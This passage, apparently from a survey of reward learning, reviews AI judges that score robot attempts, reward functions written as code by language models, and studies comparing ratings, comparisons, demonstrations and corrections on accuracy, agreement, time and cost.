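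For a judge to be useful, a robot has to improve when it trains on the scores. Lee and colleagues trained a real arm on two tasks with rewards from different sources and ran 20 trials of each resulting policy:

| Source of the reward | Soft toy moved onto a towel | Drawer opened |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward, 8 billion parameters | 50% | 80% |
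| Person | 75% | 90% |

The person marked only success or failure, but that feedback still produced the best policies. On the drawer task, the results from the person's feedback and RoboReward's differed by only two trials.

Liang and colleagues' model, Robometer, learns from progress scores and from comparisons that nobody has to judge. In some comparisons, a successful demonstration ranks above a failed attempt at the same task. In others, a video that matches the instruction ranks above one that doesn't, or a video played forwards ranks above one that partly runs backwards, as if the robot were undoing its work.

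When the model was trained on progress scores alone, its rank correlation for ordering failed, partial and successful attempts was 0.31. Adding comparisons raised this to 0.54, and including failed attempts raised it to 0.64. The model's score on a more common test, which checks whether progress scores rise steadily during successful videos, stayed between 0.93 and 0.95. A model could pass that test by giving later frames higher scores regardless of what the robot did.

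On a real arm, up to 45 minutes of reinforcement learning with Robometer raised success on one task from 20% to 85%, while training with the 4-billion-parameter version of RoboReward reached 55%. On a two-stage task, Robometer raised success from 20% to 70%, while RoboReward did not improve it. RoboReward often gave the maximum score when the arm picked up the wrong object, which ended the attempt early and taught the policy to repeat the mistake. RoboReward's developers designed it to score finished attempts, but Liang and colleagues also used it to decide when an attempt was finished.

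### The same attempt in different words

AI judges of robots can change their scores when someone rewords the instruction, much as AI judges of text can change their verdict when the answers swap places. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the same video received a score of 1 for the instruction "Pick radish, then place in pink bowl" and 5 for "After picking radish, place in pink bowl".

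They tested 2,390 recordings with an average of about nine rewordings each. The table shows how often a judge gave the same recording both a failing score (1 or 2) and a passing one (4 or 5):

| Judge | Synonyms swapped | Goal described instead of the action, or the reverse |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward, 4 billion parameters | 3.4% | 8.6% |
| RoboReward, 8 billion | 3.4% | 11.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.1% | 16.4% |
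| GPT-5.1 | 15.3% | 30.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 48.3% | 60.7% |

A recording counts if it gets even one stray score, so these figures overstate the risk from any one rewording. About 10% of the rewordings in the last column reversed the judgement GPT-5.1 gave for the original instruction. Larger general models weren't reliably more consistent. RoboReward did best, and Jeung and colleagues attribute this to its training on scored robot recordings. But they built the test from RoboReward's own benchmark, so the recordings resemble the ones it was trained on.

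Among judges with similar average errors, those that gave more consistent scores were also better at choosing the best of several attempts. A developer could reduce inconsistency by averaging the scores for several wordings, but this requires more calls to the judge.

### Rewards written as code

A language model can also write the reward formula. In Eureka (2024), the model writes a reward program, a policy trains on it, and the model reads a summary of the training and revises its code. If the summary for our robot arm showed fast trips and frequent collisions, the model might add a penalty for touching the laptop. The summary works like a critique of the reward rather than of the robot's behaviour.

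Training a new policy for every revision is slow. Tayal and colleagues describe a successor, CARD, that revises the code using feedback on trajectories, without a training run each time. Another successor, PROF, extends the approach to fixed datasets.

Zhang and colleagues also describe ELEMENTAL, in which a vision-language model writes the features and inverse reinforcement learning combines them into a reward. In most rubrics, developers set the weights by hand instead. OopsieRecover is similar to ELEMENTAL in that the model writes the cost and the person's takeover sets the threshold.

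Code is easy to read and change, and it calculates exactly what it specifies. But it can use only the variables it is given. A simulator can supply the position of every mug to the millimetre, while a robot in a kitchen has to estimate that position from camera images.

### Why robots are harder to judge than text

An AI judge reading an email sees every word the customer will see, but a judge watching a robot usually has only video, and much of what matters in handling objects is hard to see. Zhang and colleagues say that current models may miss details such as precise alignment, slight movements of an object, unstable grasps and the first signs of a failed contact, and they suggest adding force and touch sensors. OopsieRecover has the same limitation because its points record where things are but not how hard they press on each other.

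Judges may also miss events between video frames. Robometer processes eight frames at a time. If it compares two 20-second trips, the frames are nearly three seconds apart, and a mug could cross the keyboard between them. Liang and colleagues avoid this during reinforcement learning by requesting a score at every frame, which takes many more calls. A delay of a few seconds is harmless when judging an email but too long for a robot that needs feedback at each step. Judges also need a record of earlier steps to measure progress. If the task is to move two identical mugs, for example, picking up the first looks almost the same as picking up the second.

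Words also describe movements less precisely than they describe text. Someone criticising an email can write the exact replacement for a bad sentence, but nobody can dictate a path for a robot arm's seven joints, and "a bit further from the laptop" could mean 2 centimetres or 20. Pushing the arm shows the distance directly. A picture of the finished task can also supply details that the instruction leaves out, but someone has to prepare it, and a change of camera angle may make it hard to compare with the robot's result.

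The largest difference is that making many attempts is harder with a robot. A language model can write 16 answers to a question at once, but a robot has to make its attempts one after another. Each of Lee and colleagues' training runs lasted 6,000 steps, with at most 70 steps per attempt, so it needed at least 86 attempts. In Liang and colleagues' experiments, the model determined when an attempt had succeeded, but a person still had to put the objects back. Attempts also wear out the robot and can break things, whereas a language model's bad draft does no harm if nobody sends it.

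With so few attempts, each wrong score matters more. A language model that gets undeserved credit for one answer may write thousands of others whose scores offset the error. If a judge gives a robot full marks for picking up the wrong object in ten of its 86 attempts, more than a tenth of the attempts it learns from are scored wrongly.

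## Which kind teaches most when they are compared directly?

No kind of feedback does best in every test. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) made an unusually broad comparison of six kinds on ten control tasks, but a program gave all the feedback. Studies with real people cover fewer kinds, and which kind does best in them can depend on how hard the feedback is to give, how researchers test the result, and whether they count labels, minutes or dollars.

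### Six kinds from a simulated teacher

In six of the tasks, a simulated body learns to run, walk, hop or swim. Three involve driving in traffic, and in one a robot arm sweeps an object into place. For each task, Metz and colleagues trained expert agents on the true reward and saved copies at different stages of training, so they had both clumsy and skilled behaviour. From this they drew 10,000 segments of up to 50 steps. Their program then produced each kind of feedback from the true reward or the experts' behaviour:

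| Kind | What the simulated teacher provides | What the reward model learns | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | A score from 1 to 10, based on the segment's return | To predict the score | Squared error |
| Comparison | The segment with the higher return, leaving out near-ties | To score the winner higher | Bradley-Terry |
| Correction | An expert's attempt from the same starting point, if it does better | To score the expert's attempt above the original | Bradley-Terry |
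| Demonstration | The same expert attempts, without the originals | To score them above random behaviour | Bradley-Terry |
| Description | The average reward of a cluster of similar states and actions | To predict that average | Squared error |
| Descriptive preference | The better of two such clusters | To score the better cluster higher | Bradley-Terry |

For ratings, the squared error is:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\xi}\left(v(\xi) - \sum_{s \in \xi}\hat{r}(s)\right)^2$$

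Here v(ξ) is the score for segment ξ, r̂(s) is the predicted reward for one step, and n is the number of segments. The model must learn how to divide each score among as many as 50 steps. A description covers one typical step, so it doesn't require this division.

Metz and colleagues then trained new agents on each learned reward, using five datasets per task. Descriptions and descriptive preferences generally gave the best policies, but demonstrations did best on the swimming task. Across the tasks, the other kinds of feedback matched or beat comparisons. Some kinds produced agents as good as the experts on three tasks, but on others, including swimming, agents did much worse than agents trained on the true reward.

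Descriptions had an advantage that they wouldn't have with a human teacher. The program calculated the average true reward of each cluster, so the learner received 10,000 readings of the reward it was trying to infer. A person would have to assign a number to a particular combination of joint angles and motor commands. Metz and colleagues acknowledge that real descriptions would be hard to collect. Their result is good evidence for the value of information about single steps, but it is little evidence about critiques such as "the new date comes too late", which come without a number.

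When Metz and colleagues used fewer labels, comparisons still worked relatively well, but ratings and descriptions got noticeably worse. They caution that this test may be unfair to ratings and descriptions, because they sampled the original scores and clusters without recalculating them for the smaller dataset.

### Accurate rewards and good policies

An accurate reward model didn't reliably produce a good policy. On the six tasks with simulated bodies, most kinds of feedback gave rewards that correlated strongly with the true reward, though the correlations were weaker for corrections and demonstrations. Yet agents trained on demonstrations came close to expert performance with a simulated humanoid, where the correlation was low. With Ant, a four-legged body, the agents fell short of expert performance even though the correlation was high.

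The mug example shows how both can happen. Suppose a learned reward gives 1 for staying on the demonstrated path round the laptop and 0 for everything else. It correlates poorly with the true reward because it treats a small detour and a spill as equally bad, but an arm that maximises it will carry the mug safely. Another reward might score every recorded trip correctly but mistakenly give a high score to a movement missing from the recordings, such as dragging the mug across the keyboard. Reinforcement learning may well find that movement. The HelpSteer2 comparison of ratings and preferences measured the accuracy of reward models, so it doesn't show which would train the better assistant.

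Metz and colleagues also added random errors to the feedback. The rewards learned from ratings and comparisons lost the most accuracy, while those learned from descriptions were more stable. Moderate noise sometimes improved the final policy, particularly with corrections. They suggest this happens because noise mostly reverses judgments between nearly equal options, so the model relies more on pairs with a clear difference.

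It is hard to add the same amount of noise to different kinds of feedback. Metz and colleagues shifted the scores for ratings, and for demonstrations they shifted the recorded states and actions after the expert had finished. A real mistake during a demonstration is different because one wrong movement changes what happens next. How well each kind of feedback withstood noise compared with the others may therefore depend on how the researchers defined noise.

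Real people also differ from the simulated teacher in ways that random noise doesn't capture. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) describes comparisons in which most human labellers preferred the segment with the lower true return, because behaviour that earns a high reward can still look clumsy. The study had only five volunteers, and the example doesn't show how often this happens. Without added noise, Metz and colleagues' program would never prefer the lower-return segment. Its ratings also wouldn't depend on what the learner had done before, whereas people's did in the virtual dog experiment.

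### When demonstrations are hard to give

Ghosal and colleagues estimated people's rationality, β, separately for each kind of feedback and found that β also affects which kind the robot should ask for. In their simulations, demonstrations were the most informative kind when β was high, but comparisons were more informative when β was low, even if the person had the same β for both.

In the mug example, a demonstration of the near path reveals nothing about whether the teacher cares about the laptop or about speed. The teacher demonstrates this path about 5% of the time when β is 3, 24% when β is 1, and 33% when β is 0.1. Asking the teacher to compare the wide path with the direct one removes this uninformative option.

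But the robot has to know which comparison to ask for. If the teacher cares only about the mug's height and both paths are equally high, the answer will be random. Ghosal and colleagues' analysis shows that this risk grows with the number of things the teacher might care about. They conclude that a fixed rule, such as starting with demonstrations and refining with comparisons, isn't enough.

In the user study, seven participants each gave 25 demonstrations and 25 comparisons, spread over five known rewards. The learner used the feedback on four of the rewards to estimate β, then tried to infer the fifth. Estimating β especially helped when the learner could choose between the two kinds of feedback (p = 0.0001).

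People gave demonstrations using deliberately slippery controls that also ran at six steps per second, while comparisons had no time limit. The study therefore gives a reason to measure how well people give each kind of feedback, but it can't show that people are generally better at comparisons. Ghosal and colleagues also didn't account for the time and mental effort that each question takes.

### Putting several kinds into one reward model

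*Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Mehta and Losey, 2022) turns all three kinds of feedback into rankings. For a demonstration or correction, the software makes noisy copies of the path the person showed, and a neural network learns to score the person's path higher than the copies. When the person ranks several of the robot's paths, the network learns from that ranking directly. An optimiser then finds the path with the highest score, so the robot avoids a long period of trial and error next to the person.

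The first test used 15 simulated teachers and a robot arm carrying coffee. In one task the arm had to stay close to the table, and in the other it had to avoid a laptop. Each version of the method received six pieces of feedback. Two pieces of each of the three kinds led to better paths than six of one kind or three each of two kinds.

Corrections alone worked better than demonstrations alone or preferences alone. Mehta and Losey attribute the advantage over demonstrations to timing. The simulated teacher gave all six demonstrations before the robot learned anything, but gave each correction in response to the robot's latest attempt. Because the corrections were on-policy, the result doesn't isolate the effect of their form.

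Fifteen people then taught a real robot arm, five on each of three tasks. The combined method did better than all three competing methods on one task and better than two of them on the others. The competing methods differed from it in learning algorithm as well as feedback, so the experiment can't show how much the mixture of feedback contributed. Participants thought the combined method learned better, but they didn't find it significantly easier to teach. Its sessions took about ten minutes, compared with more than 15 for two of the other methods, which may have influenced their opinions.

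More feedback doesn't help if the robot can't represent what the person cares about. In a simulation with 500 teachers, Mehta and Losey tested an older method that learns weights for features chosen by an engineer. When one relevant feature was missing, extra preferences made its performance worse, because it fit every answer using only the features it had. A neural network did better than the older method when the feature was missing, but worse when all the features were available.

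Metz and colleagues combined their six kinds in a different way, by training a separate reward model on each and averaging the predictions. They also tried giving more weight to models that were more certain:

$$\hat{r} = \frac{\sum_i \hat{r}_i / \sigma_i}{\sum_i 1 / \sigma_i}$$

Here r̂ᵢ is one model's prediction and σᵢ is its uncertainty. If one model predicts a reward of 1 with an uncertainty of 0.1, and another predicts 0 with an uncertainty of 0.4, their weights are 10 and 2.5. The combined prediction is 0.8, while a plain average would be 0.5.

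Combining kinds of feedback matched the best single kind on the HalfCheetah running task, but did no better than the average single kind on a walking task. In preliminary trials on HalfCheetah, every pair of kinds without corrections did better than either kind alone. Corrections had performed worst on that task, so adding a poor source can lower the average. Weighting by certainty solves this only if the poor model's predictions are also uncertain, and Metz and colleagues suspect their uncertainty estimates were unreliable.

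### What people find easy and what they agree on

*Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning* (White, Wu and colleagues, 2023) reports a study in which 20 people gave about 14.0 ratings or 8.7 comparisons per minute. They also found rating less demanding and less frustrating than comparing.

White and colleagues' method accounts for differences in how people use the rating scale by setting the boundaries between labels so that the model assigns each label as often as the person did. If a strict judge calls 70% of the attempts bad, the lowest-scoring 70% count as bad. In some tests, with both simulated and human feedback, ratings led to better policies than comparisons. The best number of labels varied. With simulated feedback, a two-legged walker did better with five or six labels, and a four-legged robot with two or three.

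People may find it easier to compare texts than to rate them, without agreeing more on the comparisons. In a study of machine translation, *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (2018), participants scored the ease of comparing translations at 5.7 out of 10 and the ease of rating them on a five-point scale at 4.8. Yet they agreed more on the ratings. *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (2020) gives a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.51 for ratings and 0.39 for comparisons, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Researchers can adjust ratings for a harsh judge, but they have no similar adjustment for choices between two equally bad translations.

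That gap isn't conclusive, because the researchers cleaned the two datasets differently. They removed inconsistent raters from the rating data, while for the comparison data they removed translations that people disagreed about. In the HelpSteer2 data, annotators agreed more on comparisons than on ratings, both before and after filtering. Neither format seems more reliable in general.

Feedback can still be useful when the people giving it often disagree. In *Correct Me If You Can* (2020), junior professional translators corrected some machine translations and only marked the errors in others. They often disagreed with each other, but fine-tuning succeeded with both kinds of feedback. Two good translators can fix the same sentence in different ways, and a model can learn from either version.

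### When ratings and comparisons disagree

In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) independently collected ratings and comparisons of the same language model answers. They converted the ratings into preferences, so an answer rated 5 beat one rated 4, and equal ratings counted as a tie. The converted ratings and the direct comparisons gave different results for 59% of the 500 pairs that people judged and 58% of the roughly 42,000 that GPT-3.5 judged.

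In most of these disagreements, one format gives a tie and the other gives a winner. People's ratings and comparisons gave opposite winners in only 14% of pairs, but that is about a third of the pairs for which both formats gave a winner.

Some of the disagreement may come from differences between people rather than between formats. Bansal and colleagues compared one person's choices with the majority choice of three others and found 62.7% agreement, giving half credit when only one side called a tie. Scoring people's ratings against their comparisons the same way gives about 63%, so switching from ratings to comparisons seems to change the verdict about as much as asking someone else.

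The feedback format appeared to matter when Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons, then used each to pick the best of 64 answers. People judged the chosen answers against those of an older OpenAI model. When they judged by comparison, the reward model trained on comparisons raised the win rate by 11.2 percentage points, and the one trained on ratings raised it by 5.3. When they judged by rating, the gains were 4.3 points for the model trained on comparisons and 5.0 for the one trained on ratings.

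The 0.7-point difference in the ratings test is about four of the 553 answers, so that test shows no real winner. Comparisons have a larger advantage, but only when the test also uses comparisons. Researchers who test in only one format could easily conclude that it is also the better format for training.

### Labels, minutes and dollars

Some labels take more work than others. In *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (2019), ranking three options taught the learner as much per question as picking the best of five. Ranking three options allows six possible answers, compared with five for picking the best of five, and the person has two fewer options to look at. The learner may also learn faster when people can express more in each answer. In a user study in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021), people indicated how strongly they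 preferred one robot trajectory to another. The reward learned from these answers predicted their later answers better than one learned from coarser choices.

Equal numbers of ratings and comparisons can therefore take very different amounts of time and money to collect. At White and colleagues' speeds, 10,000 ratings would take about 12 hours and 10,000 comparisons about 19. Bansal and colleagues paid $150 for 24,600 ratings from GPT-3.5 and $600 for 46,500 comparisons. GPT-3.5 called about 47% of the comparisons ties, which their training method discards, so they had roughly 24,600 usable comparisons, each costing four times as much as a rating.

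Now suppose that one comparison teaches the learner as much as two ratings. This value is invented, but the speeds and prices come from the two studies:

| Budget | Ratings | Comparisons | Comparisons' value in ratings | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 labels | 100 | 100 | 200 | Comparisons |
| One minute of a person's time | 14.0 | 8.7 | 17.4 | Comparisons |
| One dollar of GPT-3.5 labels | 164 | 41 | 82 | Ratings |

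If a comparison were worth only 1.5 ratings, ratings would also win on time, by 14.0 to about 13. The table doesn't show which format a developer should buy, because its speeds and prices come from different tasks. It does show why an experiment with equal numbers of labels can't answer that question either. Larian and colleagues' proof that the set of all possible comparisons is the most informative doesn't answer it either, since nobody could afford to collect them all.

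The difference is probably greater for demonstrations and corrections. Mehta and Losey counted a full demonstration and a ranking as one interaction each, although guiding a robot arm through a whole task can take much longer than ranking two attempts. Some kinds of feedback also require setup, such as special equipment for demonstrations or writing a rubric. Setup matters less as the amount of feedback grows, so the kind that takes the least time and money for 50 labels may not be the one that takes the least for 50,000.

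### Comparisons still to be made

Metz and colleagues list real human feedback and language models as future work. None of the studies above tests the same kinds of feedback on both robots and language models. White and colleagues measured how quickly people gave two kinds of feedback, but there are no comparable figures on time, agreement and final performance for demonstrations, corrections and critiques.

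Researchers could compare the kinds of feedback directly by having the same people spend an hour with each kind on each of two tasks, teaching a robot arm to carry a mug and teaching an assistant to write emails. The researchers would also have to decide how to train on each kind. Edits, for example, can serve as targets or as preference pairs, and for summaries the better choice depended on how thoroughly people edited. Other people could then judge the resulting policies with both ratings and comparisons, while sensors recorded spills and a script checked the delivery dates in the emails.
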